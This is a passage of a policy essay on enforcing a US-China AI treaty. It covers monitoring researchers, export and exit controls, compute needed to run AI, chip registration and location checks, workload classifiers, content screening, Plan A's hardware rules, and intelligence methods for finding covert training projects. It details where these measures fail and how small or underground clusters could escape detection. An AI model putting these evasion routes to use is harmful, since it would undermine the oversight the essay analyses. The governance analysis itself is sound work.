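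The model-sharing site Hugging Face had 8 million users in April 2025, and about 4.8 million people had taken a well-known online course in machine learning. These figures are rough indications of how many people have basic knowledge of the field, while the world's 47 million professional programmers are closer to an upper limit. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier research.

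All these counts cover people who work on today's AI. But a neuroscientist who has never worked on a language model might find a brain-like method, and the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting alone attracts about 20,000 people. Scher and colleagues concede that a project on another kind of AI "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware".

### What happens when someone publishes the method

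Eight people at Google wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Before it appeared, a government could have kept track of nearly everyone who understood the design by watching them and some of their colleagues. By early 2023, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had released nanoGPT, a free program for training small transformers whose two main files have about 300 lines each. Anyone who rents a machine with eight A100 chips can use it to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2 in about four days without inventing anything.

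A simple brain-like method could spread the same way. Before publication, oversight would need to cover the discoverers and perhaps a few hundred others working on similar ideas. After publication, Hugging Face's 8 million users would be a better estimate of how many people could try it. If one in a thousand did, that would be 8,000 people, more than the estimated technical staff of all the top AI companies combined.

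The jump would be smaller if the method were hard to use. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by working with those who already have it. Training large AI models also takes such skill, but programmers can put much of it into code that others copy. The rest is easier to learn when training needs little computing power, because someone whose run fails after a week on a small cluster can try again, while a weapons designer gets few tests.

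Overseeing experts is therefore mainly useful before a discovery is published. It could help a government learn of the discovery early and keep it within a small group, but it could not replace chip controls once the method was public.

### Registers, interviews and job changes

The treaty's national agencies could keep track of researchers most simply through a register on which people in areas close to restricted research recorded their employer and field. A register of 5,000 names would be easy to keep, but it would miss the unknown neuroscientist. It would also be valuable to a hostile government seeking to recruit or threaten the people on it, so the agencies would have to guard it closely.

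Inspectors could then interview people on the register. Under the treaty, American and Chinese officials would question researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones. If each person had two interviews a year and each team could do one a day, including preparation, 40 teams could cover 5,000 people in 250 working days. Covering everyone in the conference count would take 560 teams, and Hugging Face's users would take 64,000.

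The researcher's home government could send an observer to the interview to prevent misconduct, but the observer might also stop the researcher from talking. In November 2002, the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, but many scientists would speak only with an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room. Lie detectors would not solve this problem. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, even though scientists have not shown that the tests work reliably for screening.

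Monitoring experts' employment might reveal a project through the people who join it. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Silence is weaker evidence in AI because companies already keep much of their research secret, and researchers often leave for start-ups that will not describe their work. If a fifth of 5,000 people changed jobs each year, officials would have to check 1,000 moves, nearly all of them innocent.

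### Deemed exports and visas

American export law treats some conversations as exports. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague, this counts as a "deemed export" to China, and the employer may need a licence first. Scher and colleagues list this rule among the existing laws that could help contain restricted research.

If officials added a brain-like training method to the list of controlled technologies, a company would have to work out which employees could see it. Its licence applications would give the government a partial record of who knew the method. But the rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents, so it would not stop them from sharing the method with each other. It also exempts published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish, which covers most university work. And since foreigners may make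 up more than half the researchers at top AI companies, a strict rule would seriously disrupt the companies whose cooperation a government most needs.

Visa rules can keep foreign experts from learning a method. In 2020, President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's military, and officials revoked more than 1,000 visas within months. These rules can protect American secrets, but a talented student who stays in China may do the same research there, beyond the reach of American licences and interviews.

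### China's exit controls

China is trying to keep its AI experts from taking their knowledge abroad. Its travel restrictions on staff at private companies began at DeepSeek in early 2026. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes leading researchers having to hand their passports to their employers. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that staff in advanced AI at Alibaba and other private firms needed official approval to travel.

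By late September, the authorities had told some executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children needed approval as well, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), which summarizes another Bloomberg report, adds that this is not a complete travel ban and may not apply to every restricted expert's family.

Since 15 September, new border rules have also given officials a formal power to stop a citizen from leaving China who has broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026). Someone who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after returning. China's internet regulator says the rules do not target ordinary travellers.

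These measures may slow the movement of Chinese trade secrets to American companies, which seems to be their purpose. They would do little to prevent dangerous research inside China or to stop researchers from publishing it online. They could also make a safety treaty harder to enforce, because a scientist who discovers a secret project cannot easily take the evidence abroad if the state holds the family's passports.

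Heise's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* warns that the restrictions could backfire. A young engineer who hopes for an international career now has a reason to leave China before becoming important enough to need permission to travel.

### The China Initiative

The United States tried to protect its technology through prosecutions. In November 2018, the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors charged some academics, often with hiding Chinese funding or jobs rather than spying. Several of these cases failed. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the department ended the programme a month later.

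Yu Xie and colleagues examined its effects on scientists in *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), a survey of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. An organisation that campaigns for Asian American scholars helped run the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer it.

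But Xie and colleagues, using the addresses on published papers, found that the number of Chinese-descent scientists leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. The rise began before the Initiative, and China was also offering better jobs and laboratories, so the prosecutions explain only part of the increase.

The departure of a single expert can do a lot of damage. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950, American officials accused him of being a communist and withdrew his security clearance. They then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left for China in 1955 and led the development of its first missiles.

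Similar prosecutions in AI would make researchers less willing to report accidental discoveries, and foreign researchers might leave. Rules based on a researcher's work rather than nationality would do less harm, though officials would again have to define dangerous research.

### Paying scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran. They responded mainly with money. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research and connected them with foreign colleagues. The United States later extended the idea to Iraq and Libya, according to The Diplomat (2011).

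Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) gives evidence that the payments helped. It reports a survey of Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, about a fifth of whom said they would consider working in a "rogue" state. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's account of a 2004 lecture by Ball, gives more detail. The survey covered more than 600 scientists at 20 institutes and asked about Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea. Of the scientists with Western grants, 12% would consider moving to one of these countries, compared with 25% of those without. Grants from Russian sources alone did not have the same effect.

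The account gives an overall share of 21%, but half the scientists had Western grants, so the figures for the two groups imply 18.5%. It does not explain the difference, which could come from how the researchers weighted the answers.

The result is less certain than Ball's conclusion that "the programs work" suggests. Scientists who won Western grants may already have had more Western contacts and better prospects at home. The Science and Technology Center programme paid for the survey, which was meant to assess the programme's own work. Russia's nuclear ministry refused access to its institutes, so the survey left out many of the people who knew most about bombs. And scientists who say they would consider moving may never go.

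In practice, few Russian weapons specialists seem to have sold secrets by 2000, according to *Swords into Market Shares*, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories. But nobody had a full count. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that about 300 former employees of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated, and that no one knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons. In 1992, the former director of a Biopreparat institute offered to work for the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

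Scientists could also pass on their knowledge without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a shift from scientists leaving Russia to foreign specialists coming there for training. In July 1998, the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. An AI researcher could teach such students by video call.

Retaining experts would cost far more per person in AI than it did in Russia in the 1990s, because AI salaries are much higher. Paying 5,000 people $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, which a rich country could afford, but paying 70,000 would cost $70 billion. Many would accept less if a treaty had closed their field and they had few other offers. Payments would probably work least well on researchers who believe in what they are building. Paying people to give up dangerous research might also encourage others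 to take it up.

Paying people to stay also depends on their government's consent. Russia left the Science and Technology Center in 2015, and the Center moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan.

### The Khan network

One of the worst leaks of nuclear knowledge came from someone who would not have been on a short list of top experts. In the early 1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He helped translate technical documents about Urenco's centrifuges, which others had invented. He copied designs and supplier lists, returned to Pakistan in 1975 and used them to build the country's enrichment programme.

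Khan and his partners later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Dutch officials had suspected him before he left the Netherlands, and Western intelligence agencies followed his activities for decades, but they broke up the network only after officials diverted the ship *BBC China* in October 2003 and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

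A register limited to the best researchers would miss people like Khan, who have access to a secret without being leaders in their field. At an AI company, this could include a systems administrator or a translator. Khan's customers needed thousands of precision parts, which had to be manufactured and shipped, and evidence of this trade finally exposed him. Governments would lack such evidence against someone selling a compact training method, because the seller would have no parts to ship.

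### When AI does the research

AI systems are starting to do some of the work that makes experts worth watching. Scher notes that the leading companies are trying to automate their own engineers' and researchers' work. People still matter, but he expects AI's share of the work to grow substantially within several years. He thinks AI would probably be doing a large share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty came into force.

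The answer depends largely on whether AI can invent training methods or only test them. A regulator could check for the ability to invent by giving a model a budget for experiments and asking it to match a recent human invention. The model would need to have no prior knowledge of that invention, or the test would only measure its memory.

For now, a secret project probably still needs someone with original ideas, but with AI agents it may need fewer engineers to test them, which would make it harder to find. As an invented example, if each member had a 2% chance a year of exposing the project, a team of 50 would have a 64% chance of being exposed within a year, compared with 6% for a team of three using AI agents. Agents also make published methods easier to use, because someone who cannot turn a paper into working code can ask an agent to do it.

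Scher thinks the change would help governments in one way, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. Companies already use automated filters to look for customers trying to make biological weapons, and could extend those filters to restricted AI research. Scher expects that to be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the filters cover every use would be much harder.

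Governments could also try to stop companies from building models that can do such research. Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research. These limits would make models much less useful to programmers and would not remove capable models that people had already downloaded.

Scher concludes that once AI can do the research well enough, a secret project will need computing power but no human experts. Copies of such an AI have no passports or job histories for governments to track, and a small model may run on a home computer. Governments that had switched from monitoring chips to monitoring people would then have to look for chips again, including those running AI researchers.

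## Does running the systems still take enough computing power to control?

If a home computer could one day train a general AI, governments might still limit what people do with it by controlling the chips needed to run it. That would work only if running it took a lot of computing power. One copy might need very little, but replacing a company's whole staff, or doing years of research in weeks, takes thousands of copies, which may need a data centre.

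### What one copy needs

Today's language models take far more compute to train than to run. Training involves processing trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while running a finished model involves processing only the tokens for the task at hand.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that running GPT-5 takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, and that a person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in a working day. At 200 billion FLOP per token, the compute used in a 10^25 FLOP training run would be enough for GPT-5 to do about 830,000 years of one person's work. But GPT-5 often needs more tokens than a person would. On software tasks that take people an hour, it typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, which reduces the figure to between 25,000 and 250,000 years.

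With a ratio this high, a company that has just finished training a model can use the same chips to run very many copies of it. *Counting AGIs* quotes Davidson's guess that this would be 3 million copies for GPT-5.

Brains seem to have a much lower ratio. Byrnes (2023) points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that turning a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of that engineer's work. He compares this with an estimate of "several hundred million" for AI by the writer Holden Karnofsky, which he thinks Karnofsky extrapolated from language models. The two numbers differ by a factor of about 10 million. The GPT-5 figures above give a smaller gap, between 1,000-fold and 40,000-fold.

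Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference, except that different algorithms need different amounts of training. Some people argue that a brain could usefully keep learning for millions of years if the person lived that long, but Byrnes thinks this explains at most part of the difference.

Byrnes also gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming computer from January 2023 could run one copy of an AI that thinks at human speed and does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal once a second or less on average. If a computer needs one operation per signal, it would need at most about 10^14 FLOP a second. The graphics card Byrnes has in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP a second.

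Byrnes considers 10^14 a generous upper limit, because a program could use the brain's learning algorithm without imitating every neuron. He compares this to running old console games on a computer. One programmer needed a 3-gigahertz machine to reproduce a 1990 games console exactly, but less exact programs had run its games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

Others expect a copy to need more. Epoch AI uses a figure of 10^15 FLOP a second for a brain, which is about one H100 at the rate used earlier. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17, or about 300 H100s for each copy. Memory may also be a problem. Byrnes first thought that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes. In 2024, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people who had memorised thousands of books. The new limit is more than the 24 gigabytes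 of memory on an RTX 4090, but he stood by his original estimate.

His estimate also allows about three years for researchers to improve the method after it becomes widely known. The first copies could need much more hardware, so government controls on deployment might briefly work better than they would later.

### What many copies need

Suppose one copy of a human-level system needs one graphics card that draws 500 watts and costs $2,000. The table shows what different numbers of copies would require. It assumes an average American home draws about 1.3 kilowatts, a figure derived from a comparison in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. The last column assumes the copies work around the clock.

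| Copies | Power before cooling | Average US homes using the same power | Cost of cards | People needed for the same hours, at 40 a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 kilowatts | 4 | $20,000 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 500 kilowatts | About 400 | $2 million | 4,200 |
| 100,000 | 50 megawatts | About 39,000 | $200 million | 420,000 |

An operation with 100,000 copies looks like a data centre because it needs a large building, a special electricity connection and a lot of cooling. Ten copies draw less power than a home charger for an electric car, so from outside the operation looks like a household that uses a lot of electricity. A thousand copies are harder to classify because they use 500 kilowatts, as do plenty of ordinary businesses.

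Controls on deployment can therefore limit scale. They can also limit speed, because a copy that thinks 100 times as fast as a person needs roughly 100 times as much computing power as one that thinks at human speed. Economic use is even easier to control, because a company that replaces thousands of workers with AI has customers, accounts and electricity bills, and will probably rent its chips from a cloud provider. A small project has to buy or rent more hardware to grow, which gives the authorities a chance to notice it.

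The low ratio Byrnes describes would help with control. Twenty years of training at 10^14 FLOP a second comes to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in a month and a half. Those chips could then run about 160 copies at human speed, or only about a dozen if each copy needed 100 gigabytes of its own memory. Unlike a large AI company today, a small group that trained a brain-like AI would not immediately get millions of workers.

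But controls on deployment cannot prevent such a system from existing, and they can do little about small-scale misuse. Byrnes thinks one or a few AIs as inventive as von Neumann could probably arrange to have a new pandemic virus made and released. Another operator's 100,000 properly supervised copies would do little to reduce that danger unless they were working on defences.

Byrnes doubts that the ratio of training compute to running compute matters much for policy. Even if only a few closely watched companies could train a general AI, he expects its parameters to leak eventually. Anyone who had them could then fine-tune the system with little compute, and he considers that about as risky as training one from scratch.

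The hardware needed for a large operation may also shrink. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the power needed per copy fell as fast, 100,000 copies would draw under 4 megawatts after one year and about 300 kilowatts after two. Power needs will probably fall more slowly, since part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips. Even so, limits on new chips could come too late. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could simultaneously run 33 to 171 million agents based on leading models, or billions based on efficient open models.

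### Tools for controlling AI while it runs

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI in use and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial service. The ratings are for large providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Ansari treats AI that people run on their own machines as a gap in coverage, and rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that operates the AI itself.

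**Customer checks** are nearly ready for large rentals. The main providers already link each request to an account, and American export rules give some data-centre operators a reason to find out who their customers are. Ansari's earlier survey of hardware controls rates full identity checks on people who rent chips as "near-term". A single provider could easily introduce these checks, but providers would have to share information to see a customer's total use.

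These checks work best if AI takes a lot of computing power to run. Heavy users then have to rent from a cloud company, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains, but efficient models let them move to their own machines. The paper predicts that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, will speed up this move.

Checking customers' identities reduces their privacy because a company then holds their identity details alongside a record of what they did. Anthropic's privacy policy, for example, allows it to collect identity documents and biometric data in some circumstances. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Requiring identification only above a minimum rental size would spare ordinary users, but it would also exempt someone running ten copies of a system.

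**Chip registration and location checks** would show a government where the hardware is. A register would give every AI chip an identity number and record its owners from manufacture to destruction. To check a chip's location, servers at known places send it a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that location checks would require several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. He rates registers and software-based location checks as near-term, but thinks versions that resist tampering still need research.

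For a company, the main drawback is that officials learn how much computing power it has and where. For individuals, the harm could be much greater. A gaming laptop that regularly reported its position would give the government a record of its owner's movements. An oppressive government could also use a chip register to find and shut down opponents' computers.

**Workload classification** infers what a chip is doing without reading the data on it. Existing classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy from the power draw of a single chip. But even a classifier that wrongly flagged only 3% of a million harmless jobs a day would produce 30,000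 false alarms daily.

A classifier of this kind can detect that a chip is running AI, but not whether the AI is designing a virus or marking homework. Brain-like AI would be harder to classify because it would learn while it worked, so it might have no separate training stage for a classifier to recognise. There are also no examples of its power use to train a classifier on. Classification is less intrusive than reading people's messages, but it still reveals what kind of work someone does and when. On a home computer, that would include when somebody was at the keyboard.

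**Content screening** would extend the filters that large AI companies already apply to users' requests and the AI's answers. Scher points out that running AI takes relatively few chips, so screening would give inspectors high confidence only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster.

Of the five tools, it also intrudes on privacy the most, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. Filters can reduce the intrusion by passing only suspicious conversations to a person, but someone must then decide what to do about them. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Alexander, 2026) describes a case from Canada, where a gunman killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the killer's account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to tell the authorities, and the company decided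 the posts did not meet its threshold for doing so.

**An approved-model list** would be the strictest option, because chips would run only the models on it. According to openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger suggested such a list to Canadian MPs, along with tracking the location of chips. Scher thinks a list of permitted models makes more sense than a list of banned ones, because testers cannot reliably prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

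Officials would need proof of which model the chips were running. Some of Nvidia's data-centre chips have secure hardware that could help, but Ansari found that none of the four large providers offered this kind of proof through its ordinary AI service. The closest precedent is the software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which Scher says has a poor record. Another problem is that a brain-like system would change its own parameters as it learned, so the model on the chip would soon differ from the one officials had approved.

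Enforcing an approved-model list would not require collecting much personal information, since the chip could check models itself. But people could no longer run whatever software they liked on their own hardware, and a student with a new model would need official permission to try it.

### Plan A's rules for chips

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the proposal for a US-China agreement, uses several of these tools. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, summarises the hardware rules in a reply to critics who called them dystopian. Chip factories, companies that buy AI chips and data centres that house them would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell the chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually,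 software on the chips would let either government stop them at any time.

Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. The governments would then move the chips to licensed sites, where each side could send auditors. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years to develop. Reliable controls inside the chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and another 4 years before enough of the new chips were in use.

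Companies would bear most of the loss of privacy. Nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop, and the plan would stop companies from keeping records of consumers' conversations with AI. However, after 2030 it would ban training new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, though people could keep the ones they already had.

The plan exempts consumer hardware at first because ordinary devices are badly suited to training. By its estimate, training one frontier model, meaning one as advanced as the best of its day, would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. A government might barely manage that, but not in secret. Alexander adds that the largest successful training run spread over separate locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than consumer hardware.

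If AI made the economy grow very fast, factories might produce so many consumer devices that one organisation could collect enough of them unnoticed. Under the plan, governments would therefore act if production seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. They could introduce cap-and-trade, limiting total production and letting manufacturers buy and sell the right to make chips. Alternatively, manufacturers could sell unlimited numbers of consumer chips redesigned so that they could not train AI. Governments could also combine the two policies, capping only the old designs.

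Cap-and-trade would cost buyers money but reveal nothing about them. Redesigned hardware would not need to send information about its owner either, but it would prevent some harmless uses, such as a student training a small model at home.

### If training became 1,000 times cheaper

Plan A's safety margins depend on how much compute training takes. The table applies a thousandfold saving to four of its figures.

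| Figure today | Why it is reassuring now | After a thousandfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10% of phones and computers could train one frontier model | Nobody could collect them secretly | 0.005–0.01% would be enough |
| The largest run across separate sites reached 0.1% of frontier scale | It was far too small to matter | The same run would match today's frontier |
| 1.5% of AI chips might stay hidden | A secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage | The hidden chips could train as much as fifteen times the whole stock can today |
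| Consumer-chip rules begin at about twice current production | Governments have until the mid-2030s | Devices already in people's homes would be more than enough |

If about 8 billion phones and computers are in use, 0.01% of them is still 800,000 devices. That is too many for a hobbyist, though a large company might own them. Byrnes's estimate of one gaming card implies an even larger reduction in computing power.

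The estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade matters most, because the plan uses that time to make AI safe. Alexander accepts that the estimate could fail. He writes that "trustless deals become impossible" once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. He thinks ordinary progress in chips and algorithms would take decades to reach that point under the plan.

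A brain-like method might arrive sooner. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant asked whether the plan's model of secret projects allowed for a brain-like design. Another replied that sudden leaps to methods that need much less compute than the frontier have been rare, and that Plan A gives no particular reason to expect more of them. This is a fair reason to think a leap unlikely in any one year, but it is less reassuring for a plan that has to last until 2040, especially when investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into looking for such a leap.

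Redesigned consumer chips would not help much after such a leap. They would reach people only as old devices wore out, and engineers who had made a chip unsuitable for training language models could not be sure it was unsuitable for an undiscovered algorithm. The plan's inspections of data centres would still let the two governments see who was running AI on a large scale and stop it, but they would need other sources of information to find someone with a dozen graphics cards.

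## Could intelligence agencies find hidden projects and share what they find?

Finding someone training AI on a dozen graphics cards would be a job for intelligence agencies, which already look for secret weapons programmes. They could spot a large covert project by its building and electricity use. A small one offers few physical clues, so they would depend on informants, payment records and intercepted messages. They would also have to convince other governments of what they found before the project succeeded, without exposing their sources.

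### What a project gives off at each size

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling equipment is often the best outward sign of a data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out what AI facilities of different sizes need. The table combines their figures with Scher and colleagues' views on how easily investigators could find each one.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | What else looks similar | Could investigators find it? |
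|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | Aluminium smelters, desalination plants | Easily |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 known data centres, some factories | Probably |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Unclear |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses | Hard below this size |

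The clues disappear quite suddenly as a cluster shrinks from 10,000 chips to 1,000. A cluster of 10,000 fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of towers looks odd. Below 5 to 10 megawatts, towers are uneconomical, and the data centre uses the same cooling equipment as a hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones.

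That is a single test using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. They can also count chips. Epoch AI has found the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unexplained, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to hunting for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to make many small sites work as one. Tracking would also have to cover chips that have already left the factory, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

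A government could also try to hide a large cluster under the sea or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that 100,000 H100-equivalents could run under the sea, but only in demanding conditions. Heat would reveal the site only in very shallow or calm water, although maintenance boats might attract attention. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and its builders could pretend to be digging a mine. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors would struggle to find such sites if the operators were careful. They might learn more from suppliers, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips.

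Scher and colleagues rate eleven methods of locating chips, including satellites, sales records and informants, for clusters of different sizes. Satellites and electricity records don't help find a cluster of 100 chips. A group could keep sixteen H100s in a garage with good air conditioning, though sales records, monitoring of the black market and whistleblowers could still help foreign governments find them. None of the eleven methods is useful for finding a single H100. Scher also knows of no way to find every cluster of about eight H100s, which was enough capacity to develop around half of the improvements Barnett studied.

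### People, money and messages

An agency that cannot see the hardware has to start with people who might be doing the work. Scher suggests intercepting their communications, recruiting informants close to them and searching financial records for signs that they are hiring staff or renting chips. This is more promising against a company than against three friends, since buying sixteen H100s leaves a payment that investigators would have reason to question, while buying a gaming card does not.

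Identifying suspects in the first place is harder. Scher thinks agencies could use the methods that have exposed secret weapons programmes, but expects AI research to be harder to find than those programmes. Chips are the only input to AI research with a noticeable physical presence, and the research needs relatively few of them.

Some researchers would reveal themselves by publishing their work, because they believe in open science or oppose the rules. An AI agency could find these researchers by searching papers and code, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, searches scientific papers for signs of undeclared work. But it would usually find them too late to stop others from copying the method.

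Sting operations could catch a project earlier. Officials might pose as recruiters for a secret laboratory, or as customers trying to rent unregistered chips. Even a few well-publicised cases would make people wary of such offers. But stings would miss a group that recruits nobody and already owns its computers, and a government could not easily run them in another country.

### Insiders, interviews and warrants

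Scher expects whistleblowers, along with ordinary intelligence gathering, to be the most effective way of finding covert projects. Whistleblowers can report things satellites can't detect, and people working on a secret superintelligence may be frightened enough to report it. He proposes anonymous channels and large rewards, modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A reward scheme for AI whistleblowers would need another source of money, because a government running a secret project is unlikely to pay a fine.

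Informants also need protection. In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at an Israeli nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs of the country's secret weapons programme. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid governments to retaliate against people who report violations, and would cancel any secrecy contract that prevented such reports. Other countries would offer informants and their families asylum, travel documents and a safe route out.

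Such asylum has precedents in American law. A 1949 law lets the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues say governments could also pay informants, but warn that other countries may regard this as bribing their citizens to defect. China's exit controls would weaken all these protections.

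Whistleblowing works best against big projects because more people know the secret. It would be much less likely to expose a project run by three people using AI agents.

Scher lists four other measures against covert projects:

- **Interviews.** There is a precedent for questioning researchers: the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit.
- **Lie detection.** Polygraph results are unreliable, but a suspicious one could still lead investigators to look more closely. Better technology would make both interviews and leaders' promises more believable.
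- **Orders from the top.** In 1973, the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, told all employees to report any activity outside the agency's legal powers. A president could similarly tell officials that joining a secret AI project is a serious offence, even if a superior orders it. A president who had secretly approved the project could make the same speech, however.
- **Search warrants.** Researchers keep notes, code and results, so a search might produce good evidence. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each search. This would make it harder for a government to protect its own project or for foreign officials to search wherever they liked.

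A warrant would be most useful once investigators knew where to search, because it could not help them choose among thousands of homes and offices.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 50,000 groups are capable of training a dangerous AI, and ten of them are secretly doing it. An agency's screening method flags 90% of covert projects and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent groups. It would flag nine of the ten covert projects, but also 1% of the other 49,990 groups, or about 500. The chance that a flagged group is guilty is therefore 9 ÷ 509, or just under 2%.

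These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever an agency is looking for something rare. To make half of its alarms correct with one test, the agency would have to reduce its false alarms from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,500. It could do better by combining different kinds of evidence. If a second test were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, both tests would flag about eight covert projects and five innocent groups. A group flagged by both would then have around a 62% chance of being a covert project.

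Real tests would rarely be so independent. A start-up that wants to hide its work from competitors might use encrypted messages, refuse to discuss its research and buy chips through another company, so every test could wrongly flag it for the same reason.

The agency would also miss some projects. If it has a 90% chance of catching each of the ten, the chance of catching them all is 0.9^10, or 35%. Catching most cases might be good enough for tax fraud, but a single missed project could create a dangerous AI. Adding a second test makes misses more likely, because a project remains under suspicion only if both tests flag it.

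At the consumer-hardware stage, there would be far more possible suspects. If 8 million people could try a published method, the number who used Hugging Face in 2025, the same 1% error rate would produce 80,000 false alarms. Investigating them would take a lot of police work and subject tens of thousands of innocent people to surveillance or searches, which is a matter for domestic surveillance law.

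### What agencies have found and missed

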